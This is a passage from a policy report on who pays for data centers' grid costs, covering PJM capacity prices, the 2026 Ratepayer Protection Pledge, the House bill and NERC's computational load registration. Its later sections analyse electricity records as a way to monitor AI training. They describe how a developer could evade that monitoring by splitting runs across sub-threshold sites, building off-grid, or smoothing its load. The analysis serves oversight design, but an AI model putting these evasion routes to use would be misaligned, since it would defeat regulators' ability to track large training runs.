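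The closest evidence is another calculation by PJM's monitor, which removed only the data centers that PJM expected but that weren't yet running. They accounted for $21.3 billion of the cost of the three auctions through 2027–28, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. That is nearly as much as the $23.1 billion for all data centers, because the last few thousand megawatts of demand raise the price the most. Most of the cost that data centers added for PJM's customers therefore came from ones that weren't yet running. If those data centers open, customers will at least have paid for power plants that the region needed, but otherwise they will have paid higher prices because of a shortage that didn't happen.

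Uncertainty about data center growth can also raise prices before anyone cancels a project. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists it among the reasons that companies are reluctant to build new power plants in the region.

The new tariffs have produced little evidence either, because 30 of the 38 that Beer and colleagues counted took effect in 2025 or 2026. Estimates of their savings, such as E3's model of Dominion's GS-5 rates, rely on assumptions about what would happen if a customer left.

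To measure stranding, researchers would need records showing how much capacity each customer reserved, when it promised to use that capacity, and its highest draw in each month since. They would also need the cost of the equipment the utility built for the customer, how much of that cost had not been recovered when the customer left, and what the utility collected in minimum bills, exit fees and collateral. Finally, they would need to know what the commission did with the remainder in the next rate case, and whether another customer had taken over the equipment by then.

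Utilities already have most of this information, since they bill large customers by their peak demand. It is usually confidential, as Meta's usage reports in Louisiana are. Regulators could release totals for groups of customers without revealing any one company's data. PJM could also publish its forecast and the actual figure for data center demand in the year that ended in May 2026, which would show whether that year's customers paid for demand that never came.

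With those records, researchers could compare bills at utilities that lost a large customer with bills at similar utilities that didn't, and follow both through at least one rate case. Until there are enough data center cases, they could study factories instead. Beer and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that Intel's delayed chip plant in Ohio was costing AEP Ohio money, although the utility said its price increases were unrelated.

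Early cases would probably understate how much stranding could cost, because a utility with a long waiting list can replace a customer that leaves.

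## Can the promise that data centers pay their own way be enforced?

In 2026 the largest AI companies publicly promised that other electricity customers wouldn't pay for their data centers. A utility can't collect money on a public promise, so those customers' protection depends on how much of the promise utilities and states write into contracts, tariffs and laws.

### What the companies promised

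On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They made five commitments:

- Build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs."
- Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates for power and equipment brought online for them, "whether they use the electricity or not."
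- Hire and train local workers.
- Help keep the grid reliable, and make backup generators available in shortages when possible.

The third commitment addresses stranded costs, but a company can keep it by paying its negotiated rates, even if those rates recover only part of the cost. In the earlier 500 MW example, an 85 percent minimum bill covered only about half of the first year's fixed cost.

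The first commitment, to pay the "full cost" of new generation, seems to require more than paying negotiated rates. If Meta leaves Louisiana when its contract ends in 2041, it will have paid its negotiated rates but, by Entergy's estimate, only about half of the 30-year cost of the first three gas plants. The pledge has no rule for deciding whether that would be enough, and it doesn't state how long a company's obligations last.

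The promise also doesn't say what counts as new generation. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that a restarted nuclear plant or an existing agreement with a project already under construction might qualify.

President Trump described the pledge in stronger terms than the companies had. He declared in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. The proclamation calls the pledge national policy but doesn't set a penalty or assign an agency to check compliance.

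Three AI companies had already made their own promises. In January, Microsoft promised in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) to "pay our way" so that its data centers don't raise local electricity prices. Its handout for local residents, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), adds that the company will pay rates high enough to cover its electricity costs. The program centers on communities where Microsoft builds, owns and operates data centers, so it is unclear whether the promise covers the large amount of computing it rents from companies such as CoreWeave.

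A week later, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* leaves the details to a separate plan for each region. According to the real estate publication Bisnow, OpenAI said that it and its partners would underwrite all of the required infrastructure investment in Wisconsin. The promise doesn't clearly cover computing that OpenAI rents outside Stargate.

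Anthropic published its promise on February 11 as *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*. Taken literally, the title covers more than equipment costs, because a data center can raise the market price that other buyers pay even if it covers its own bill. To keep such a promise, Anthropic would need ways to estimate the increase and reimburse the people who paid it. Anthropic hasn't signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. In late November, it was not among the more than 300 organizations listed on the pledge's website.

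### Who could hold a company to its promise?

The main pressure on signers is reputational and political, according to Perkins Coie. *Expose the Heist*, from the left-leaning think tank CEPR, calls the pledge a "pinky swear." Four legal routes could add to that pressure, though most require rewriting the promise in another form.

The most direct way to enforce the promise is a contract. Once a company agrees to a minimum bill, collateral and a guarantee from its parent company, the utility can demand the money and sue if it isn't paid. Without those terms, a utility might argue that it built a substation in reliance on the company's public pledge, but a court would probably ask why it hadn't insisted on a signed agreement. Households would have an even harder time, since they normally can't enforce a contract between a utility and another customer.

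A state commission regulates utilities, so it can't order Microsoft to keep a pledge made in a blog post. But without suing anyone, it can refuse to approve a weak contract, set the terms of a tariff, or make the utility's shareholders bear a shortfall, as Michigan's commission did with DTE. Consumer advocates can quote a company's pledge in these cases, and Perkins Coie expects commissions to use the pledge as a benchmark even for companies that never signed it.

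A state law can bind both the commission and the developer. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro wants to make the state's sales tax exemption for data centers depend on meeting standards that include paying for new generation. The exemption could be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, which would give the state leverage over developers. The state could also withhold it without proving how much a data center had raised anyone's bill.

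Consumer protection law is less suited to enforcing the promise. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making false claims that a data center won't raise local prices. But they would have to prove the claim false, and economists disagree about whether data centers have raised or lowered retail prices. In federal cases, the claim also generally has to matter to consumers' choices about a product, and few people choose software because of its maker's electricity contracts. A successful case would more likely end in a fine or a corrected statement than in payment for an idle substation.

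### Adding utilities and governors

On July 23, the White House expanded the pledge to utilities, cooperatives, data center developers and governors. SAFE, an energy security group, welcomed the expansion because it believes protecting ratepayers depends on the people who shape rates as well as the companies building data centers. On its website, the White House responds to doubts that the pledge is enforceable by pointing out that state regulators and electricity buyers and sellers have all now joined.

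In an addendum to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), 23 governors promised to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." Governors don't set electricity rates, and in Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors signed, voters elect the commissioners who do. All 23 governors are Republicans, and Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026). The addendum therefore doesn't cover Virginia, Pennsylvania or Michigan, which have Democratic governors.

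Some of the evidence that the pledge works also predates it. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) credits the pledge with "already delivering real relief" and cites DTE's agreement with Oracle, which Michigan's commission approved in 2025. It also cites Meta's payment of all the costs of connecting its Louisiana data center, which was already part of the 2025 settlement there. Connection costs are a small part of what Entergy is building for Meta. The other examples may show companies accepting better terms, but a utility's forecast of customer savings doesn't prove that customers will receive them.

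### Does the pledge need state laws?

In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue that the pledge must be enforced, but welcome it as a sign that companies and politicians now agree on the basic remedies. A year earlier, the industry's advocates were arguing that data centers would lower rates. Klaus and MacCarthy wrote the paper for the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

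Klaus and MacCarthy argue that states need to act because the federal government, which doesn't control retail rates, can't carry out most of the pledge itself. They found that only some states had adopted any of the pledge's elements. Georgia's legislature considered a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' costs but didn't pass it. California told its commission to study cost shifts without requiring any protection. Texas made large customers pay connection costs upfront but rejected separate rates for them. Klaus and MacCarthy want legislatures to set the policy and direct commissions to implement it, perhaps with the help of a model tariff from the national association of state regulators.

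The opposing view is that companies and commissions are already moving in this direction. *A Pledge for Power*, from CEBA, an association of large electricity buyers, notes that the companies had been contributing to grid costs for years. Many utilities have adopted large-load tariffs, and companies have a strong commercial reason to accept them. By Klaus and MacCarthy's count, local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. A company that leaves one county with a large bill may face more opposition in the next.

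That pressure is strongest when a company wants permission to build and weakest when it is closing sites. It has no effect on a bankrupt company. Keeping the promise also may not win over opponents. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers, but only 15 percent of those opponents mentioned energy costs as a reason.

The history of the tariffs also suggests that voluntary action wasn't enough. According to American Affairs, data center companies insisted to utility commissions for several years that they shouldn't be treated very differently from other customers. Large technology companies opposed AEP Ohio's first proposal, but Ohio's commission then imposed strict terms. Some utilities have also fought customers who offered to pay for their own equipment, which would have kept it out of the rate base.

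Commissions can often act without a new law, as Ohio's and Virginia's did, so Klaus and MacCarthy's argument is strongest where existing law prevents them from acting. Mississippi's governor signed the July addendum, but a 2024 state law, which only the legislature can change, prevents the commission from altering a utility's contract with a large data center.

### The bill that the House passed

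The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), the act would amend a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which lists standards that state regulators must consider. They must reach a decision on each standard, but they can reject it.

The standard in the committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), is strict. Utilities would design rates to recover the full added cost of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve a large data center, even if the customer cancels its contract or stops buying power. The customer would have to provide financial assurances or contributions before the utility started building.

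The House standard goes beyond the existing tariffs. Suppose the 500 MW site closes after five years, with $1,750 million of the utility's investment unrecovered. Under Dominion's GS-5 terms, which guarantee about 70 percent of the example's demand charges, the owner would owe about $84 million a year for nine more years, or $756 million in total. Under the House standard, the rate would have to be designed to recover the full $1,750 million.

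But the text has several limits:

- It covers only computing sites with a peak of at least 100 MW, while AEP Ohio's and Dominion's tariffs start at 25 MW.
- It applies only to customers that request or sign a contract after the bill becomes law.
- States would have a year to start considering the standard and two years to finish.
- A state could skip the process for any utility if it already had a comparable standard, had held a proceeding to consider one, or had put one to a vote in its legislature. The exemption doesn't depend on the result, so a state that had voted the standard down would qualify.

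These exemptions help explain why analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already underway in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill usefully expressed support for state action but that its direct effect would be "more limited."

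Steel producers and other large power users dropped their objections to the bill after the committee limited it to computing sites, but the data center industry still complained about late changes, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote on September 17. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected and offered his own bill, which would require large users to finance the grid equipment they need. A Republican blocked Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 30, the House bill won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Four Democrats supported it, but their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless," according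 to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill again by early December. If it doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start over. Democrats fairly object that states could ignore the standard, but blocking the bill left states that have done nothing with no federal duty to examine the problem.

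### If a signer sells its site

Suppose a signer builds the 500 MW site, runs it for five years and sells it to an investment fund that never signed the pledge. The seller can argue that its promise no longer applies because it covered only data centers the seller owns.

If a data center is sold, the utility has to rely on its contract, and above all on the seller's guarantee remaining in force. A tariff protects the utility more dependably than the pledge because it applies to whoever takes service at the site. The House bill might not help, since a buyer that takes over an old contract may not count as a new customer.

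Meta moved most of its Louisiana project to Beignet before it signed the pledge, and neither Beignet nor its main backer, Blue Owl, was on the White House list in late November. Entergy's customers therefore still depend on Meta's capped guarantee.

The American Affairs essay proposes treating grid access as a right that its owner can sell or reassign. If a data center failed, its capacity could pass to a new user without another long application. But selling the right wouldn't raise much money if the whole industry were cutting back.

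### If the tenant never signed

The pledge may not apply to the data center in Barker, New York. Neither its owner, TeraWulf, nor its tenant, Fluidstack, was on the White House list of signers in late November. Google signed the pledge and guaranteed Fluidstack's lease, but the guarantee doesn't clearly make the site one of Google's data centers.

A tenant's signature may not help much either. Oracle and OpenAI both signed, but their signatures give DTE no claim beyond its contract with Oracle's Michigan subsidiary and whatever Oracle has guaranteed. A tenant that hasn't signed may pose little risk if its landlord has a strong contract with the utility. The tenant then pays toward the minimum bill through its rent.

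Many landlords have signed the pledge, including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Vantage. They can keep their promise to pay for unused power only if they have the money, and the most likely reason for a landlord to have unused power is that its tenants have stopped paying.

In May 2026 Microsoft asked Nevada's commission to approve a tariff that would extend its promise to companies that never made one, by requiring all large customers to pay for infrastructure built specifically for their projects (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). Customers would continue to pay the standard charges for the rest of the grid, so the tariff would leave open how to divide the cost of strengthening lines that everyone uses.

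## What do electricity regulators already know about large computing sites?

To decide who should pay for supplying power to a data center, a utility has to know where the site is, who signed for the power, how much the site reserved and how much it uses. AI governance researchers, who study the laws and institutions that could control how companies build and use AI, want much of the same information.

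### Why AI governance researchers look to compute

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a government has little hope of tracking them. Compute is easier to track because it comes from chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. The most capable models have also generally taken the most compute to train, so a government that knows who has a lot of it knows roughly who could build such models.

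Some AI rules already rely on this link. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law passed later that year uses the same figure, and the European Union's AI Act uses a lower one, 10^25. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, a fixed threshold eventually misses models that would have led the field when lawmakers chose it.

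*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms: it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep it from particular people) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Electricity only partly shares these properties.

Compute is detectable because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips in one building or a few. Electricity use is at least as detectable, since a 500 MW data center can't connect to the grid without the utility knowing years in advance. An off-grid site has no utility, but its gas plant normally needs an air permit and is easy to see from a satellite. Small sites are much harder to identify because a few megawatts of AI chips use about as much power as an ordinary factory.

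Electricity can't be withheld as selectively as chips. A chip maker can refuse to sell to one company, but a utility that cuts off a data center stops all the work that runs there, perhaps including a hospital's records system as well as an AI lab's training run. A site with its own power plant also may not need the utility.

Utilities measure electricity more accurately than any government counts chips. But how much computing a megawatt-hour supports depends on which chips are in the building.

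Electricity does worst on the fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A rule that binds those few companies affects almost every buyer. The United States alone has about 3,000 electric utilities, and an AI company can bypass them by buying turbines to generate its own power. Electricity records are therefore more useful for finding out who has compute than for controlling who gets it.

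### What the records contain

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Utility, and increasingly the grid operator | Location, size, voltage and planned opening date |
| Service contract | Utility, and sometimes the state commission | Reserved capacity, ramp schedule, the company that signed |
| Meter data | Utility, and the grid operator for some sites | Power drawn, usually in intervals of an hour or less |
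| Ownership | Utility, and soon NERC for the largest sites | The companies that own and operate the site |
| Backup plant | Utility, grid operator, state air regulator | How much of its own power the site can produce |

The earliest sign of a planned site is its request to connect to the grid, often made several years before any chips arrive, but many proposed sites are never built. Service contracts are more reliable evidence, and a contract's ramp schedule, which sets out when the site's power supply will increase, is a forecast of how fast the site will grow over the next four or five years.

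Utilities have kept most of these records separately. PJM proposed a joint one-year review in November, Howland reported, and under it PJM would see connection requests itself. Its board also told staff in July to take a "Large Load Registry" to FERC, according to POWER Magazine.

Meter data can be very detailed. Dominion's engineers know that the data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, have together drawn as much as 4,247.6 MW, and those in neighboring Prince William County as much as 2,186.2 MW. FERC's June orders would add live metering for many more large customers.

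Grid operators need to know what backup power large sites have because they may ask the sites to use it in an emergency. On July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, PJM warned large customers around Washington, Baltimore and Northern Virginia that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, which enforces NERC's standards in the region. PJM never ordered the switch.

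No US agency combines all this into one list of data centers. The European Union requires any data center whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report its energy use every year to a common database, but the public sees only national and EU totals.

### The morning 3.8 GW left the grid

Federal regulators are now building a partial list of large computing sites in the United States because they worry that data centers can disconnect from the grid all at once, a concern unrelated to AI safety.

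At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a cable on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and Dominion engineers, gives the apparent cause as overheating from badly tightened bolts. The line short-circuited, and protective equipment shut it off within about a twentieth of a second. The equipment then switched the line back on several times, in case the fault had gone away, and shut it off again each time. This is a normal response to a fault, and the equipment worked as designed.

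A short circuit briefly lowers the voltage nearby. Because such dips can harm computers, many data centers switch to batteries and generators when they detect one. Within half a minute of the first short circuit, 2,970 MW of data center load had left the grid. This loss of load pushed the voltage too high, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left in response. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, a little less than the two waves combined. All of these figures are preliminary.

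A power grid has to match generation to demand from moment to moment. PJM's plants were producing nearly 4,000 MW more than the region was using, so the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. The surplus flowed to neighboring regions, raising PJM's exports from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in thirty seconds. Operators turned down power plants and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the thirty minutes that NERC allows. The data centers came back within half an hour.

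PJM reported no significant harm to reliability. But high frequency and voltage can damage equipment or set off further disturbances, and the second wave of data center disconnections was one such disturbance. The 2026 event was also two and a half times as large as those in July 2024 and February 2025, when about 1,500 MW dropped off each time. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers, "we feel they are disconnecting too early." Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect too easily, and PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

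Dominion could measure the load almost second by second as it disconnected, but PJM and Dominion hadn't anticipated how the protection systems in so many buildings would react to the same dip. Much of NERC's plan is meant to collect information about those systems.

### FERC's order and NERC's registration plan

NERC keeps a registry of the companies that own or operate important parts of the grid. Registered companies have to follow NERC's reliability standards and can be fined if they don't. Data centers have been customers of these companies and have had no duties of their own.

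In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, listing "essential actions" for grid companies that serve data centers or might get a request from one (NERC 2026). The alert doesn't bind those companies' customers, but NERC had already started to write standards that would.

On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC made that work compulsory. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directs NERC to file standards for connecting computational loads safely by December 31, 2026, along with rule changes that would let it register the companies responsible for those loads. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027. NERC was already aiming for the end of 2026, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." The order set no size threshold, and Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards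 for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) points out that it placed no immediate duties on data centers.

NERC's first draft, from April, had one category, the Computational Load Entity. It covered sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), with more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). On August 19, NERC (2026) replaced it with two categories. A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains a site, and a Computational Load Operator runs it. NERC also raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV.

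A site meets the definition for registration if it mainly contains computing equipment and gets its power through equipment connected to the high-voltage grid. The definition lists AI training, AI deployment, ordinary software and cryptocurrency mining together, so registration won't show which sites are for AI. The definition also adds up a site's connections, so an owner can't stay under 50 MW by using several smaller ones. Other bodies use different definitions. MISO's proposal defines a computational load as a site above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of demand from computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

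The July event sped up the schedule. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes an August 13 letter in which NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, cited the event and urged industry leaders to pass the standards on the first ballot. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported that the standards had passed the final ballot by mid-October. NERC then needed its board's approval, and it filed its proposal with FERC in November, ahead of the deadline, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). PJM filed a separate proposal the same month.

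The proposal has three new standards. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by the Texas grid operator, summarizes the August drafts. The filed versions may differ in detail.

- Under the first, CLO-001, grid planners must collect data for their computer models, and site owners must help with the studies. The data include how the site reacts to disturbances, the amount or percentage of computing equipment, and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)." Planners need an update at least every 13 months, and whenever the site changes substantially.
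- CLO-002 covers daily operation. Owners and operators must supply whatever data grid operators need to monitor the site in real time, keep a line of communication open, train their staff to take instructions, and follow them.
- CLO-003 requires recorders at the main transformer and on the site's circuit breakers, with synchronized clocks, so that engineers can reconstruct an event like the one in July.

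The "expected use" item would be the most interesting for AI oversight. Planners want it because training models may strain the grid differently from answering customers' questions. If owners have to declare what a site is for and update the declaration every year or so, planners will have information that meters can't provide. But owners write the declarations themselves, and planners who care about voltage have little reason to check whether "AI training" means one large model or a thousand small ones.

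None of these duties applies yet. FERC has to approve the standards before NERC can enforce them. Each of the three has its own implementation plan in the package NERC (2026) put out for comment, so they may start at different times. Meier told Texas companies to prepare for them "beginning in 2027." The first set also leaves out the rule that would have mattered most in July, ride-through, which requires sites to stay connected through a brief voltage dip. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027. PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), a draft rule from September, would apply to the same 50 MW and 100 kV sites.

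### From megawatts to training capacity

A company training AI at a 50 MW site, just large enough to have to register, could run roughly 33,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.5 kW including its share of the server, network and cooling.

Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose they reach 35 percent of that speed. The site then performs

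33,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate, a site at NERC's threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, large enough to meet the California law's definition, in about 100 days.

Newer chips shorten the time. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that filled many of the sites opened in 2025 and 2026, has 72 chips in a rack that draws about 120 kW. With cooling and other overhead, each chip accounts for around 2.1 kW and is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

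| | H100 | GB200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, all included | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Chips at a 50 MW site | 33,000 | 24,000 |
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 per second | 2.5 × 10^15 per second |
| Time to 10^26 operations at 35% of peak | 100 days | 56 days |
| Electricity used | 120,000 MWh | 67,000 MWh |

The estimate is rough. If half of the site's power goes to ordinary cloud servers, the time doubles. If the developer trains at 8-bit precision, as some now do for much of the work, a Blackwell chip runs twice as fast and the site passes 10^26 in 28 days. A regulator who knows a site's megawatts but not its chips could easily misjudge the time by a factor of four.

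NERC's decision to raise the registration threshold seems to weaken AI oversight more than grid reliability. Losing a 20 MW site is a minor event for a grid operator, but with Blackwell chips such a site can perform 10^26 operations, a legal threshold for advanced AI, in about 140 days. The April draft would have covered sites of this size, which will now stay off the registry.

The same arithmetic makes meter readings quite useful for ruling out training runs. Even if Blackwell chips ran at peak speed throughout, 10^26 operations would take about 23,000 MWh at 16-bit precision or 12,000 MWh at 8-bit. A site with those chips that used only 10,000 MWh in a year can't have performed that many operations in that year.

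### What a meter can't show

It is much harder to confirm a large training run from electricity use than to rule one out. If filled with Blackwell chips, the 1,383 MW data center planned for Saline Township, Michigan, could perform 10^26 operations every two days. Its monthly electricity bill would be the same whether OpenAI used those operations to train one enormous model or to answer millions of people's questions.

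A site's pattern of power use gives some hints about whether it is training AI models or running them for users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes power swings of tens of megawatts as a result. Demand from people using a chatbot dips at night. A site that stays near its maximum power around the clock for two months, with sudden drops when something fails, is probably training.

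But a billing meter averages power over 15 minutes or more, which hides the rapid swings. NERC's recorders would catch faster changes, though they are meant for explaining disturbances. Companies have good engineering reasons to smooth their load with batteries or by running pointless calculations on idle chips, and a company that wanted to hide a training run could do the same. Training and ordinary use are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use, and they fill quiet hours at night with jobs that can wait.

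A utility account also doesn't identify who is using the chips. In Saline Township, the utility's customer is Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. Under NERC's definitions, that subsidiary would probably register as the operator, and whoever holds title to the buildings would register as the owner. OpenAI, whose models would run there, might not have to register. A site that rents chips to hundreds of customers would look the same in the registry as one with a single tenant.

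The registry may omit some of the largest sites because NERC's definition covers only those that get power through equipment connected to the high-voltage grid. Amazon's planned 7.6 GW off-grid data center in West Texas could be the largest computing site in the state, but it would fall outside the definition, even though the registry could include every 50 MW bitcoin mine in Texas.

A developer can also split a training run among several sites. Google has said that it trained its 2023 model Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, though it owned all of them and wasn't trying to hide the run. Two 40 MW sites in different states could share a run of 10^26 operations and finish in about five weeks with Blackwell chips, and neither would have to register. Splitting a run is a less effective way to avoid registration for the largest models. A run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take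 about 280 MW, or six sites just under the threshold, linked by fast connections. A developer with that much power probably already has a site on the registry.

Secrecy is a simpler problem, but it affects nearly every record in the table. NERC publishes the names of registered companies, so outsiders would learn who owns and operates the largest grid-connected sites. The technical data that owners submit would normally stay confidential, since it could help someone attack the grid. Utilities' customer records are mostly confidential too, as Meta's are in Louisiana. Without its own legal right to see the confidential information, an AI agency would know little more than the public does.

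### What cloud companies can see

Companies that rent out computing know many things that utilities don't. A cloud company such as Microsoft or CoreWeave knows which customer rented which chips, how many, for how long, and who paid. It can usually see how much data moves between the chips, which helps it distinguish a single large training run from thousands of unrelated jobs. It can learn all this without reading the customer's code or data.

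In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries. A cloud company would keep records of its largest customers, verify what they report, secure the chips, and help enforce the rules. They compare this role to that of banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that covered only foreign customers. American cloud companies would check these customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

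| Question | Utility or NERC | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a very large computing site here? | Yes, if it uses the grid | Yes, for its own sites |
| How many chips, and which? | Rough estimate | Yes |
| Who is using them? | Often only the landlord or operator | Yes, unless the customer resells |
| Training or ordinary use? | Weak clues | Often |
| Which model, and what can it do? | No | Usually not |
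| Does the record come from someone independent of the AI developer? | Yes | Not if the company trains its own models |

Google and Meta train models on chips they own, so any cloud records of that work come from the developer itself. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to AI companies in which they have invested billions of dollars, and customers that large can switch providers if theirs shares too much information. These customers can also split their work among several cloud companies, so that no single company sees the total.

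Electricity use is comparatively hard to fake, because the utility needs an accurate reading to get paid and has no stake in whether a training run gets reported. Suppose a developer tells an AI agency that it has 20,000 Blackwell chips at a site, which would draw around 42 MW, but the meter shows 300 MW. There may be a legitimate explanation, such as a hundred thousand ordinary servers in the next hall, but the agency would know to ask, and an inspector could check.

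## Could access to power be made conditional on AI safety?

If an AI agency found a site drawing 300 MW, far more than its 20,000 declared chips would use, it would need some way to make the owner explain. Electricity regulators have strong leverage because a large data center can't use the grid until a utility agrees to connect it. Some AI safety advocates want governments to ask about the AI, as well as the power demand, before a data center is connected. Regulators haven't done this so far, but they already attach many other conditions to power.

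### What commissions can already require

Commissions regulate utilities, not data centers, so they reach a data center through the company that serves it. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, a New York University study based on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states, lists five kinds of authority that still give them a great deal of influence:

- Rulemaking. In September 2026 the Texas commission adopted rules for connecting large sites. It had proposed stricter ones in March, but it dropped a nonrefundable fee and extended the deadlines for sites to start drawing power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.
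- Rate setting. Ohio's commission approved the tariff under which AEP Ohio's data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.
- Permitting. A utility that owns its power plants usually needs the commission's permission to build one, as Entergy did for Meta's gas plants in Louisiana.
- Planning. Many utilities must file long-term forecasts and plans for meeting demand. In July 2025 Georgia's commission approved a plan that kept coal units open longer, largely because Georgia Power expected so much demand from data centers.
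- Advising. California's legislature told its commission to study whether data centers shift costs to other customers.

Idaho combined several of these powers in one law, House Bill 911, which took effect in July 2026. A new customer above 50 MW can get power only under a commission-approved contract. The contract must pass a "no harm" test and show that the customer will pay its full share of the cost of new plants and lines (Glosser 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). An AI safety condition could take the same form, but the harm that Idaho's commissioners assess is financial.

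### Cutting off large sites in Texas

Texas has gone furthest in controlling large sites after they open. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives ERCOT three ways to reduce their demand when power runs short:

- Utilities must be able to cut off large customers that connected after 2025 during a "firm load shed," when operators black out some customers to save the rest of the grid. The law exempts certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities, but not data centers.
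- Once ERCOT has used nearly all its market tools, it can have a utility order a site of more than 75 MW to run its backup generators or use less power. This applies to sites whose generators can supply at least half of their demand.
- Large customers can sell ERCOT a promise to cut back, with at least 24 hours' notice.

A stricter rule applies to data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. In July 2026 the Texas commission applied it to Crusoe Load Two, a planned 260 MW AI data center that Crusoe is building with Google beside the Goodnight wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. In a grid emergency, the data center must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes and gets no compensation, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026).

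The companies objected that Crusoe's neighboring data center already had to shut down in an emergency, and that the two together could free up only the 265.5 MW that the wind farm could produce. The commission answered that if only one shut down, the other would use the wind power, leaving none for the grid. Crusoe also argued that such quick shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated that as a business risk the developers had accepted in return for faster access to power. The conditions bind any future owner of the site.

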